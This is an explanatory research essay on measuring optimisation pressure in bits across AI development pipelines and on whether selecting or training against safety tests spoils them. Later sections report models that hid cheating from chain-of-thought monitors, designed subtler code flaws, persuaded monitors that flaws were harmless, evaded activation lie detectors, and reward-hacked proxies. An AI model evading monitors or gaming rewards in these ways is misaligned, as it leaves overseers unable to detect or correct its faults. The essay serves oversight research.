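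For AI, the ceiling limits what one round of selection could produce by accident. If a dangerous ability requires 40 independent features, each with even odds of appearing, a laboratory would need about a trillion candidates to expect one with all 40. Training or repeated selection could still build the ability one feature at a time if each feature improved the score. Opening Dawkins's combination lock in a single round would take 108 bits of selection, far more than any pool of candidates could supply, but it is easy if each correct letter is kept from one round to the next. Wentworth's ceiling therefore applies to choosing from a fixed pool, not to breeding new candidates from the winners.

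### How far selection shifts the whole distribution

Selection can multiply the chance of any outcome by at most N, which is log2 N bits. A second measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average logarithm of how many times as likely each outcome is after selection as before, taken over the outcomes that selection produces. Natural logarithms give the result in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits.

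Researchers commonly use this formula for keeping the best of n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Every possible answer can be ranked on a scale u from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), so that an unselected answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on it. All n drafts fall below u with probability u^n, so the best of them has density n·u^(n−1). This is also the factor by which selection makes an answer at u more likely. Averaged over selected answers, ln u is −1/n, so the average logarithm of the factor is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

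For n = 64, the formula gives 4.16 − 0.98, about 3.17 nats, or 4.58 bits. This is less than 6 bits because only an answer at the very top of the scale becomes 64 times as likely, and answers slightly lower down gain less.

Beirami and colleagues show that this formula, which earlier papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In their simplest example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Picking the best of n draws makes the better output almost certain when n is large, but this can at most double its probability, so the true KL never exceeds one bit. The formula's value keeps growing with n, and at n = 64 it is more than four and a half times the true KL.

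The formula is accurate when the model has so many possible answers that it is unlikely to repeat one. A question such as "What is the capital of France?" breaks this condition, and with Google's Gemma 9B model the formula was already loose at about 20 drafts. Beirami and colleagues propose a better estimate, which uses the probability the original model gave to the chosen answer. A program can compute that probability for a piece of text, but nobody can calculate the probability that a training recipe would produce a particular set of weights, so for the run loop an overseer has only the upper bound.

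Quantilizers reach a higher KL for the same cap. Beirami and colleagues analyse an equivalent method, in which a program keeps drafting answers until one passes a fixed threshold. If 1 answer in 64 passes, the KL is exactly ln 64, or 6 bits, because every passing answer becomes 64 times as likely. The method takes 64 drafts on average, and its answer beats an unselected one slightly more often than the best of 64 does. But for a given KL, best of n does better, which matters if the aim is to improve answers while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

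A small KL suggests that a selected model still behaves much like the original, and Beirami and colleagues mention that risk-management teams might use it to check that a model stays close to a safe reference. This check is weak for rare traits, because raising a trait from 1 in 10,000 to 0.64%, a 64-fold increase, need only add about 0.03 bits to the KL. Two processes with the same KL can also offer very different guarantees. Keeping the best of 64 can never raise that trait above 0.64%, but another process with the same KL of 3.17 nats, such as reinforcement learning, could raise it to about 42% if it changed only how often the trait appears. An overseer who worries about rare faults should therefore ask for the largest factor by which any outcome could have become more likely, as well as the KL, which is an average.

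### What the bits leave out

Both measures depend on the reference distribution. Yudkowsky says his figure is relative to a prior measure of how likely outcomes would be without optimisation. For the 64 models, the natural reference is the distribution of models that the recipe produces. If the reference were instead all possible settings of the same network's weights, most of which compute nothing useful, even the worst of the 64 would count as the product of an enormous search.

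One reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a post that reviews several such measures, argued in the comments that finding the right default distribution is the whole problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the number of bits assigned to the same outcome depends on the place. Counting the bits therefore requires knowing what would have happened anyway. This is a serious difficulty for a general theory of optimisation, but a smaller one for a laboratory that records its recipe, because the laboratory could at least train a few models without selecting any and see what the recipe produces.

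Bits also don't measure how good or harmful a result is. Stuart Armstrong's post *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) objects that a solution could be ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and that an AI that found it would be nothing to fear. Several commenters defended the measure. One wrote that such a case means the world doesn't allow much improvement in that direction. Another imagined a problem in which half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 out of 1, so one bit is enough to reach 0.99 and a hundred more can add at most 0.01.

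The defence is fair, because the measure was meant to describe how narrow a target is. But an overseer cares about consequences, and hitting a wide target can have serious ones. Yudkowsky himself describes a switch that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed, and setting it takes one bit. If half of a laboratory's candidates would leak private data, a choice between two of them could be as dangerous as a search through thousands. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to include the size of the stakes in the formula, but in one version, adding a terrible outcome that has no chance of happening can make the measured optimisation arbitrarily low.

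Log2 N can also overstate how much selection accomplished, partly because test scores are noisy. Suppose that half of the variance in scores reflects real quality and half is chance. The best-scoring of 64 models is then on average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean in real quality, compared with 2.3 if the tests were perfect. A laboratory with perfect tests could do as well by choosing from 13 models, which is 3.7 bits of selection. The rest of the 6 bits went towards selecting for luck. Noise doesn't make the winner safer in the same proportion, because Np is still the limit for a trait that the noisy test happens to favour.

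Similarity among the candidates also reduces the number of bits. If the 64 models come from four recipes and all models from one recipe behave alike, the laboratory is choosing among only four options and exerts at most 2 bits of selection. If all 64 are identical, it exerts zero bits. The number of models a laboratory trained therefore gives an upper limit on the selection in one round. For a closer figure, an overseer has to look at how much the models differ and how well the test distinguishes them.

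## How many bits does a development pipeline exert, compared with training?

A laboratory usually makes a series of small choices rather than one big choice among finished models, and the bits from these choices add up. The table below gives an invented example for a single model. Each row shows the number of options at one stage and the equivalent number of bits.

| Stage | Options | Bits, at most |
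|---|---|---|
| Training configurations | 16 | 4 |
| Random starting points ("seeds") | 4 | 2 |
| Checkpoints from the chosen run | 32 | 5 |
| Post-training variants | 8 | 3 |
| Ship or hold | 2 | 1 |
| Whole pipeline | 32,768 combinations | 15 |

Each figure is an upper limit, because similar options, noisy tests and lenient choices all lower it. Neighbouring checkpoints of one run behave much alike, so if the 32 checkpoints show only eight distinct behaviours, that row contributes 3 bits, not 5. Choosing among seeds contributes almost nothing if the starting point hardly affects the result. Short pilot runs are an imperfect guide to the full-size model, so using them to compare configurations contributes less than 4 bits. If the team accepts any of the best four post-training variants (versions of the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant), that row falls to 1 bit.

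The release row assumes that the laboratory ships at least half of the models that reach the release decision. If it ships nine in ten, the decision exerts only 0.15 bits. If it usually holds a model back and builds another, the extra models should be counted as candidates too.

Because this laboratory chooses stage by stage, it needs 16 pilot runs, 4 full runs and 8 rounds of post-training, rather than 32,768 fully trained models. The limit on how likely selection can make a rare trait is the same as if it had trained them all, because each stage can multiply the trait's probability by at most the number of options at that stage. A trait that would appear in one model in a million if every choice were random could therefore reach a probability of 3.3%. For a trait that would appear in one model in 10,000, the calculated limit is above 100%, so it doesn't exclude any outcome.

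Small counting errors matter little on this scale. Doubling the options at each of the first four stages adds 4 bits. Leaving out an earlier round of development is a larger error, since a round of the same size adds 15 bits.

### What gradient training takes in

Gradient training takes in far more information. In pre-training, a model guesses the next token of a text and the training program corrects every guess. According to *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, these corrections usually provide about 1 bit per token. The first stage of training the larger Olmo 3 model used 5.5 trillion tokens, so it would have provided about 5.5 trillion bits. That is enough to memorise the text, but more than the model could store. The paper cites earlier research in which networks stored about 2 bits per weight, which would be about 64 billion bits for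 a model of this size.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* gives a higher estimate for GPT-4, about 3 bits of storage per training token. It counts the full size of the stored weights, roughly 30 bits each. Even at the lower figure of 2 bits per weight, pre-training can store about four billion bits in Olmo 3 for each bit in the ledger.

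Reinforcement learning takes in much less. In a typical episode, the model writes an attempt at a task and a program marks it as a pass or a fail. The usual policy-gradient methods then work out which change to the weights would make that attempt more likely, and multiply the change by a single number, the advantage, which measures how much better the attempt did than average. The model and its attempt determine the direction of the change, and only the advantage depends on the reward. The update therefore can't contain more information about the reward than the advantage does:

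I(G; R) ≤ H(Adv)

Here G is the update, R is the unknown rule that assigns rewards, I is the information that one contains about the other, and H(Adv) is the average information in the advantage. The bound follows from the data-processing inequality, which states that processing a signal cannot add information to it. A pass-or-fail mark has two possible values, so an episode carries at most one bit, regardless of the length of the attempt or the size of the model. A hundred thousand episodes therefore carry at most 100,000 bits.

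Thinking Machines applies this to two real runs. Its own run used 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 maths problems, which gives at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning, went through 5.3 million episodes, which gives at most 5.3 million bits. The smaller figure is more than 20,000 times the total in the ledger.

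Most episodes carry less than a full bit. The essay *bits per sample* points out that a mark is informative only if it is hard to predict. If the model passes with probability p, the average information per episode is at most

−p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

A pass/fail reward carries at most 1 bit per episode when the model passes half the time, 0.47 bits when it passes one time in ten, and 0.08 bits when it passes one time in a hundred. At a 1% pass rate, 100,000 episodes carry at most about 8,000 bits, and a model that never passes learns nothing. A reward with 16 levels could carry 4 bits per episode, and Thinking Machines notes that methods which also learn to predict what an agent will observe might extract much more.

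### How much a few bits can change

These ceilings limit how much information can reach the model, but a model may need very little of it. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on school maths problems while letting only 13 numbers change. Fixed random matrices spread those numbers across the network. The run had about 90,000 episodes (7,500 problems, four attempts at each, three passes), so it supplied up to 90,000 bits. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, so they could store at most 208 bits, yet accuracy rose from 76% to 91%.

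The size of that gain depends on the set-up. In another set-up, with harder training problems and a different evaluation, the model already scored 88% on the same school maths test before this training. Training 13 numbers raised its average over six maths tests from 40% to 50%, while training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55%. Morris and colleagues also mention that the Qwen models' pre-training data may have included similar problems, in which case the 208 bits may have activated an existing skill more than taught a new one. They also tried seven learning rates for each size of update and kept the best, which is outer selection of up to 2.8 bits.

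*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) offers an explanation for such results, though its author calls the explanation speculative. Most of the bits in pre-training help a model predict words that have no bearing on any particular task, whereas the single bit from a reinforcement learning episode is entirely about whether the model succeeded at the task. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce large gains in as few as ten steps, but only if the model already succeeds sometimes. The essay adds that retraining a model on its own successful attempts works less well, even though every token then provides a signal.

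If this is right, the number of bits is a poor guide to their effect, and 15 well-aimed bits may matter more than thousands of others. The essay assumes that the reward measures exactly what developers want. When it doesn't, concentrating bits on the reward is also an efficient way to produce results they don't want.

### Bits aimed at the overseer's tests

Outer selection often uses the same tests that an overseer relies on. A reinforcement-learning run on maths may take in 320,000 bits without any of them concerning a safety test, while all 15 of the ledger's bits could concern it. Suppose the test has 15 yes-or-no questions and each choice in the pipeline happens to determine some of the answers. Fifteen bits could then be enough to get every answer right, even if the models were only guessing.

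The ledger also covers only one model, but a team that finds a good data mixture or learning rate will probably reuse it in later models. After ten generations like the one in the ledger, the latest model could reflect up to 150 bits of selection, although only 15 would appear in its own records. The real figure would be lower, because some choices stop applying when a team changes its data or design.

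One laboratory's choices also affect other laboratories' models. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) describes how research teams try many models, publish the best, and borrow one another's designs and code. Each published model carries some information about the shared test set, and newer models inherit it. If 20 laboratories publish their models and everyone builds on the most successful one, that choice adds at most 4.3 bits, which no laboratory's ledger includes.

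Adaptive search adds still more bits, because developers learn from every score, not only the winning one. Suppose an AI research agent submits 50 models in turn and learns each time only whether the new model beats the best so far. Picking the best of 50 fixed models would take 5.6 bits. But this agent uses the earlier replies to design each new model, so different replies would have led to different models. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) count the possible sequences of replies in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. If 7 of the 50 submissions are improvements, including the first, which always counts as one, there are up to 14 million sequences. Each could have produced a different winner, so the ceiling is 23.7 bits.

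The same reasoning undermines the post-training row of the ledger. The 3-bit ceiling holds if the team draws up all eight variants beforehand. If the team instead designs them one at a time and learns only whether each is an improvement, the ceiling is 7 bits. It is higher still if the team sees full scores.

Arora and Zhang summarise how far adaptive search can push test scores from true scores in the worst case. Suppose developers try t models on a test of N questions. If they design all the models before seeing any score, the largest gap between a test score and the true score grows in proportion to √(log t / N). If they see each score before designing the next model, the gap can grow in proportion to √(t/N). For 1,000 models and 10,000 questions, ignoring constants, the two gaps are about 3 and 32 percentage points.

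### Rip van Winkle's Razor

These wide limits allow for everything developers might have learned from a test. Arora and Zhang get a narrower limit by counting only the information that remains in the finished model. They imagine an expert referee who knew everything about machine learning, mathematics and statistics when the test set was created, then fell asleep like Rip van Winkle. After waking, the referee has to rebuild a new model from a written description and the training data. The model's description length, k, is the number of bits in the shortest description that would let the referee reproduce the model's claimed score.

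The referee doesn't have to reproduce the weights. Training starts from random numbers, so a second run ends with different weights but a similar score. The description has to work for at least half of the possible starting points. That is why a network with millions of weights can have a description of a few hundred bits.

The description can name any technique older than the test without explaining it. Momentum, a long-established way of smoothing training steps, takes only a word or two. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, came after the ImageNet test set of labelled photographs. It may have become popular because it raised scores on such tests, so the description has to explain it in full, which takes about 100 bits.

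The bound says that, with high probability, the gap between the model's test error and its true error is at most

c √(k/N)

where N is the number of test questions and c is a small constant. The proof starts from a single model that owes nothing to the test. Its score on N randomly drawn questions is an honest sample, and the chance that the true error exceeds the measured one by more than ε is at most e^(−2Nε²). There are only 2^k descriptions of k bits, so the referee could build at most 2^k models from them. The referee knows nothing about the test, so this list of models would be the same whichever questions the test contained. The chance that any model on the list has a misleading score is therefore at most 2^k · e^(−2Nε²), which becomes small once ε is somewhat larger than 0.6 √(k/N). Developers may have used the test in any way they liked to find their description, because the bound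 covers every description of that length.

Arora and Zhang counted the bits in descriptions they wrote of two image classifiers, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-264. They turned equations and network designs into graphs, and counted the English text as either 1 bit per character or 10 bits per word from a vocabulary of 875 words. They did the calculation both with and without assuming that the referee knew about AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest. AlexNet's designers developed it on data from 2010, so its design may not depend on the later test set at all.

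The next table gives their results for a test of 50,000 images at 95% confidence. For models with low error rates, their exact formula is tighter than the simple bound because low error rates vary less from sample to sample. The measured error was 4.49% for ResNet-152 and 5.29% for DenseNet-264.

| Model and cost of English | Bits if referee knows AlexNet | Limit on true error | Bits if not | Limit on true error |
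|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, 1 bit per character | 426 | 7.39% | 729 | 8.49% |
| ResNet-152, 10 bits per word | 556 | 7.89% | 1,032 | 9.49% |
| DenseNet-264, 1 bit per character | 362 | 8.08% | 741 | 9.55% |
| DenseNet-264, 10 bits per word | 454 | 8.47% | 980 | 10.35% |

The table also gives a rough measure of how much ResNet-152 inherited from AlexNet. With English at 1 bit per character, the description of ResNet-152 is 303 bits shorter if the referee already knows AlexNet. Those bits describe methods that ResNet-152 took from AlexNet, and a record of ResNet's own development might not mention them as choices.

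The proof also applies to the ledger, provided that the test affected the model only through the listed choices. On a safety test with 1,000 questions, at 95% confidence, the true failure rate of a model chosen without looking at the test could be up to 3.9 percentage points above the measured rate. After 15 bits of selection, it could be up to 8.2 points above, and after ten generations and 150 bits, up to 23 points. These are worst cases, in which every bit of selection went towards making the measured failure rate lower than the true one.

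One weakness of the Razor is that its referee is imaginary. Nobody can ask an expert who has been asleep since 2012 whether 426 bits are enough, so the estimates depend on the researchers' judgement of what such an expert would understand. The bound also covers only the error in the test score, so a model can have a short description, an accurate score and a serious fault that none of the test questions cover.

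### Replacing the referee with an AI agent

Bertran and colleagues carried out the thought experiment with AI agents. A Claude Opus agent, the explorer, developed models for eight tasks, including image recognition, language modelling and predicting which answers people prefer. The explorer saw its scores on a validation set, a set of examples kept apart from training. A second agent condensed the explorer's method into a prompt of at most 32 tokens. A third agent received the prompt and the training data, but not the validation data or the explorer's code, and tried to match the result. The third agent came within 5% of the explorer's score, or beat it, at 38 of the 41 points where the explorer had improved on its best model. With an empty prompt, it only matched the explorer's first attempt.

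Thirty-two tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 carry at most about 530 bits, which is within the range that Arora and Zhang estimated by hand. In one language-modelling task, the explorer's design differed from the defaults in about 30 ways, yet 16 tokens were enough to reproduce its performance. With 8 tokens, performance dropped sharply.

Bertran and colleagues also checked that the method could fail. They gave explorers full access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on data the explorer had never used. Agents working from 128-token prompts failed to reproduce the validation score at all 38. They also failed at 6 of the other 64, so failure to reproduce the score is good but imperfect evidence that a model has exploited its test.

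But the third agent is a less suitable referee than Rip van Winkle, because it was trained on material from after the test data appeared. It can recognise the name of a technique that became popular because of scores on similar data. The length of a short prompt naming that technique may then leave out much of the earlier selection behind it. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that the agent may have memorised some of the validation data in pre-training, and suggest repeating the experiment with data collected after the agent's training ended.

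Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, apply the same principle to reinforcement learning. They trained a 4-billion-weight model in the ordinary way, then trained a second copy to imitate it while changing very few numbers, and rounded each of those numbers to one of five values. Their bound depends on the encoded length of this final change, not on how much searching it took to find. In maths, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was higher than the untrained model's and 6 to 11 percentage points below the compressed model's actual score.

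A long search can thus leave a short trace, and the length of the trace determines how misleading the score can be. Zhu and colleagues have shown this only for a small model answering new questions of the same kind as its training questions. A guarantee accurate only to within several points also can't rule out a fault that appears in one request in ten thousand.

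## Does selecting on a safety test spoil it less than training on it?

A laboratory that has a test for misaligned models can use it in two ways. It can leave the test out of training, run it on each finished model and discard the models that fail. Or it can add the test to the training loss, so that gradient training pushes the model towards passing. Either way the released model passes, but a pass may mean much less in the second case. Matt MacDermott argued this in 2025, and *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 post, takes up his argument in a wider discussion of using such tests in training. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, a model's written reasoning.)

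### Discarding failures or training them away

In MacDermott's example, 10% of the training ideas on a laboratory's list would produce an aligned model, meaning one with the goals its developers intended. The laboratory's test is passed by 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. The test is also easy to cheat, because any misaligned model that fails it could pass after a small change to its weights that leaves it equally misaligned.

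Suppose the laboratory tries 100 ideas and gets 10 aligned models, of which 9 pass, and 90 misaligned models, of which 9 also pass. Half of the models that pass are aligned, so a laboratory that picks ideas at random until a model passes has a 50% chance of ending up with an aligned one. If the laboratory trains against the test instead, MacDermott thinks the chance probably stays at 10%, because training would move each misaligned model to its passing neighbour. Unlike the 50%, which follows from the assumed numbers, the 10% is a guess about where gradient training would lead.

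He compares this to two people, Alice and Bob, who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker and test people by asking them to translate one sentence. Alice asks passers-by until somebody can do it, and that person probably does speak French. Bob advertises the prize and the sentence on a poster, so the first person to see it looks up the translation beforehand and collects the money.

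Only 18 of the 100 models pass, so the laboratory needs 5.6 training runs on average to get one that does, which amounts to about 2.5 bits of selection. This selection can make any outcome at most 5.6 times as likely, and here it makes an aligned model 5 times as likely. Training against the test could apply far more optimisation without making an aligned model any more likely. Discarding models that fail has the advantage because nothing has pushed the candidates towards cheating.

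But a laboratory may not be able to afford 5.6 runs. If it can afford only two, it has a 33% chance of getting a model that passes. If both models fail, it must either release nothing or release a model that failed, and only 1 in 82 failing models is aligned.

The result also depends on the test being good and alignment being fairly common. MacDermott gives an example where neither holds. If 1% of ideas produce an aligned model, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, passing raises the odds of alignment from 1:99 to 2:99, or about a 2% chance.

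### What the failed attempts reveal

The 50% figure assumes that each idea succeeds or fails independently of the others. But the same people, using similar data and methods, will have come up with most of the ideas. If alignment is harder than they think, nearly all their ideas may fail together.

Suppose the laboratory considers two possibilities equally likely. Either alignment is manageable and 20% of its ideas work, or alignment is very hard and none of them do. The average is still 10%. If alignment is manageable, the share of models that pass is

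0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%

and 18 of those 26 points come from aligned models, so a model that passes has a 69% chance of being aligned. If alignment is very hard, 10% of models still pass, and none of them is aligned. A laboratory that retrains until something passes will get a pass eventually in either case, so its chance of an aligned model is

½ × 69% + ½ × 0% ≈ 35%

A model that passes on the first attempt does have a 50% chance of being aligned. Passing first time is more likely if alignment is manageable (26%) than if it is very hard (10%), so an early pass is good news about the whole list of ideas. Each failure is bad news. After k failures and then a pass, the odds that alignment is manageable are 2.6 × (0.74/0.90)^k to 1, which gives these results:

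| Failed attempts before the pass | Chance that the model is aligned |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 34% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 3% |

Ten or more failures would happen about one time in five. A laboratory that reports only that its model passed leaves out how many models it discarded first, which an overseer needs to know. Depending on that number, a pass on the same test can mean a 50% chance that the model is aligned or a 3% chance. An overseer who wrongly believes that the first model passed will be badly overconfident.

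The count should include abandoned pilot runs that did badly on the test, even though engineers might not think of them as attempts. How the laboratory picks its next idea also matters. In MacDermott's example it picks at random, but real engineers look at why a model failed and change something. The next model is more likely to be aligned if they fix the underlying cause, but if they fix only what the test can detect, they are doing by hand what gradient training on the test would do.

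### When training on the test can be better

Bayes' rule shows what a pass is worth:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × (share of aligned models that pass ÷ share of misaligned models that pass)

The last factor is the likelihood ratio. In MacDermott's example, the odds before the test are 1:9 and the likelihood ratio is 9, so the odds afterwards are 1:1. The main reply to him is that both the prior odds and the likelihood ratio depend on how the laboratory trains its models. Training on the test usually lowers the likelihood ratio, but it may also make aligned models more common, and the odds after the test depend on the product of the two.

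For example, suppose that using the test lightly in training raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 40% and lowers the likelihood ratio from 9 to 3. The odds after a pass are 2:3 × 3, or 2:1, so the model has a 67% chance of being aligned, compared with 50% from discarding failures. If training makes every model pass, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a pass is no longer evidence of alignment, but the laboratory still does better than by discarding failures if more than half of its models are now aligned.

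This could happen if the test is harder to cheat early in training. While the model is still weak, it may be able to pass only by behaving well. If the values it picks up then persist, rewarding good behaviour early could make an aligned model more likely. The same test might be worthless later, when the model is capable enough to fake good behaviour.

Training on a poor test can also lower the share of aligned models. If a laboratory rewards models for admitting few mistakes, an honest model with minor faults scores worse than a dishonest one that admits nothing. Aligned models could become less likely than misaligned ones to pass the test (a likelihood ratio below 1), in which case discarding the models that fail would lower the share of aligned models further.

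The reply shows that training on a test isn't always worse than selecting on it, but not that it is better in any real case. MacDermott's claim that a cheating model is always close by is also only an assumption. Which effect is larger depends on the test and the model, so the question needs experiments.

### The debate about proxies in training

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively favours using at least some proxies in training. It points out that the usual methods already use one, because they reward models for answers that a human or AI judge likes. The post's author thinks today's assistants are mostly well aligned as a result. The post also quotes the researcher Neel Nanda, who sees no fundamental reason why training on a model's behaviour should be fine but training on its internal activations should be forbidden.

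The opposing argument is that penalising detected misbehaviour rewards both good behaviour and undetected misbehaviour. The post quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky making this point in 2022 and describes an OpenAI experiment that supports it. Researchers trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. The model kept cheating, but the signs disappeared from its reasoning.

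Josh Levy pointed out that the monitor in that experiment could read the model's reasoning but not its actions. The model therefore only had to hide its intentions, which was easier than solving the problem honestly. If the monitor had also seen the code, honesty might have been the easier option.

Other experiments in the post give this idea some support, though an AI model filled in the experimental details, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Researchers at Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to hide flaws in code. When they penalised it using a monitor that was given only the finished code, the model used its reasoning to design subtler flaws. When the monitor was also given the reasoning, the model used it to persuade the monitor that the flaws were harmless. When they used both monitors, reasoning no longer helped the model succeed without alerting the monitor that could read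 that reasoning.

FAR, a research organisation, tried something similar with lie detectors that read a model's activations. The training data rewarded lies that the detector missed. Models trained by reinforcement learning learned to evade the detector when it caught less than about 70% of lies, and they lied more than 85% of the time. When it caught more than about 80%, they lied less than 25% of the time. Models were also mostly honest when the researchers strongly penalised drift from an honest original model. So whether training on a detector produces honesty or evasion can depend on how good the detector is, and a fairly small difference may be enough to change the outcome.

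The form of the training also matters. The post suggests that when a judge catches misbehaviour, developers should have the judge describe the fault in general terms, and should then teach the model a principle that rules it out, including versions that are harder to spot. They could also repair the task that made cheating possible, or leave the offending example out of the training data. According to the post, many such responses look less bad than simply penalising what the judge catches, but it isn't obvious how leaving examples out compares with a penalty.

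### Tests with the same blind spots

Both sides value tests that stay out of training. Bronson Schoen, replying to Nanda, wrote that the core idea is having a held-out detector. Training on behaviour is less worrying because an overseer can still look at the reasoning, and training on the reasoning still leaves the activations to look at. If a laboratory trains on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, it may have no way left to check whether the behaviour is gone or hidden. Nanda answered that activations can be read in more than one way, so if training breaks one method, another may still work.

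How much a held-out test adds depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the earlier test. The 18 models that passed MacDermott's test, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned, could be given a second test with the same error rates. If the two tests make independent errors, an average of 8.1 aligned models and 0.9 misaligned ones pass, so 90% of the survivors are aligned. If the second test catches only half of the misaligned models that passed the first, 64% of the survivors are aligned. If both tests are wrong about exactly the same models, the share stays at 50%.

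A laboratory can therefore spoil a test without ever training on it, by training on another test with the same weakness. Nanda discusses this for probes, which are simple programs that look for signs of, for example, deception in a model's activations. He thinks that after training against a fixed probe, a laboratory could probably train a fresh one for evaluation. He worries more about retraining the probe every hundred steps or so during the run. The model might then learn to represent deception in a way that no probe can find, and many other methods of reading activations might fail too.

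Researchers could measure this overlap by taking models with known hidden faults, training them against one detection method, and checking how much worse other methods become at catching the misbehaviour that remains. Without such measurements, a laboratory that sees fewer alarms can't tell whether it has fixed its model or trained away its only sign of trouble.

### How the true score falls as the proxy rises

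The best-known measurements of how optimisation spoils a proxy come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which compares two methods of optimisation, selection among answers and reinforcement learning. The language models it used, from the GPT-3 series, are old, but the design is still instructive.

Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, a network that scores answers, in place of human judges. They used this "gold" model, which had 6 billion weights, to compare 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on most of these judgements. Finally, they optimised answers for a proxy's score and measured how the gold score changed.

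The experiment included the riddle of what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 drafts, the answer with the highest proxy score was a sponge, which also scored well on the gold model. Among 100 drafts, it was a rambling description of a tornado. The tornado answer had a far higher proxy score than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) but a much lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). Results on single questions are erratic, and on this one the gold score recovered with thousands of drafts. Averaged over many questions, the gold score rose smoothly at first and then fell as the number of drafts increased.

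The fitted curves use d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model's answers and the original's. For the best of n drafts, the gold score is

R = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it is

R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the method and the proxy. The first term is the initial gain, and the second is the damage that builds up later. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 drafts, about 6 nats, and then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 drafts, about 10 nats.

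Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from the original, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n did for the same improvement. Best-of-n always samples from the original model, so its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the model the last step produced, and without a penalty for drifting, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

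The curves also suggest that an inattentive laboratory could erase a model's gains much more easily by training too long than by drafting too many answers. For best-of-n, the whole gain in gold score is gone at four times the KL of the peak. If the score peaked at 32 drafts, it would return to its starting level at about 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the gain is gone at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak, but because KL grows with the square of the number of steps, this takes only about 2.7 times as many steps. A run that peaked at step 1,000 would lose its whole gain by around step 2,700. These figures are extrapolations from approximate curves.

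Best-of-n has that advantage because its KL divergence from the original model grows slowly as n increases, not because it spoils the proxy less. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked similar. Reinforcement learning had a bigger gap between the scores at first, but it reached a higher gold score at its peak. They warn against using KL to compare different methods, because a very small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour greatly and a large change may have nothing to do with the reward.

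They attribute the damage to two causes. The first is random noise in the proxy's scores, which in their simple model makes the gain smaller than it looks but never makes the gold score fall. The fall must therefore come mostly from the second cause, answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra length no longer helps. Larger proxies and more data reduced the problem, and replacing the proxy with a freshly trained one at intervals would, in theory, also reduce it.

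The experiment has important limits as evidence about safety tests, because the gold model is only a stand-in for human judgement and the language models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. Gao and colleagues say their curves may not hold for models that can.

Later work found the same pattern with other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted those results too, with about half the error of a quadratic curve.

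The problem persists in 2026. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing, and found that the reward model's score kept rising while scores on outside benchmarks eventually fell. They then had a language model periodically read the answers during training and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seemed to reward. Training could then continue for longer and produced better benchmark results. Without the penalties, the bad habits spread to most answers and even into the model's reasoning, which the reward model did not explicitly score. Adding more proxies to training helped here, as the reply to MacDermott allows, but the benchmarks measured answer quality, not whether a model was hiding anything.

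### A pass mark or the highest score

In MacDermott's procedure, the laboratory stops at the first model that passes by any margin, whereas best-of-n always takes the highest score. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) shows that these two rules have different guarantees.

Let ε be the rate at which a proxy misjudges which of two ordinary answers is better. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer beats an ordinary one. Using the proxy to pick the best of N drafts makes any answer at most N times as likely, so it makes the proxy's mistakes at most N times as common. The win rate according to the proxy can therefore exceed the true one by at most Nε. If the proxy is wrong about 1% of pairs, the limit is 10 percentage points for 10 drafts and 64 points for 64 drafts.

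Sampling too few drafts is also a problem, because there may not be a good answer among them. Sriraman and Block prove that with the right N, best-of-N gets within a logarithmic factor of the best win rate that any method can guarantee. If N is too large, it can still choose answers that score well on the proxy without being good.

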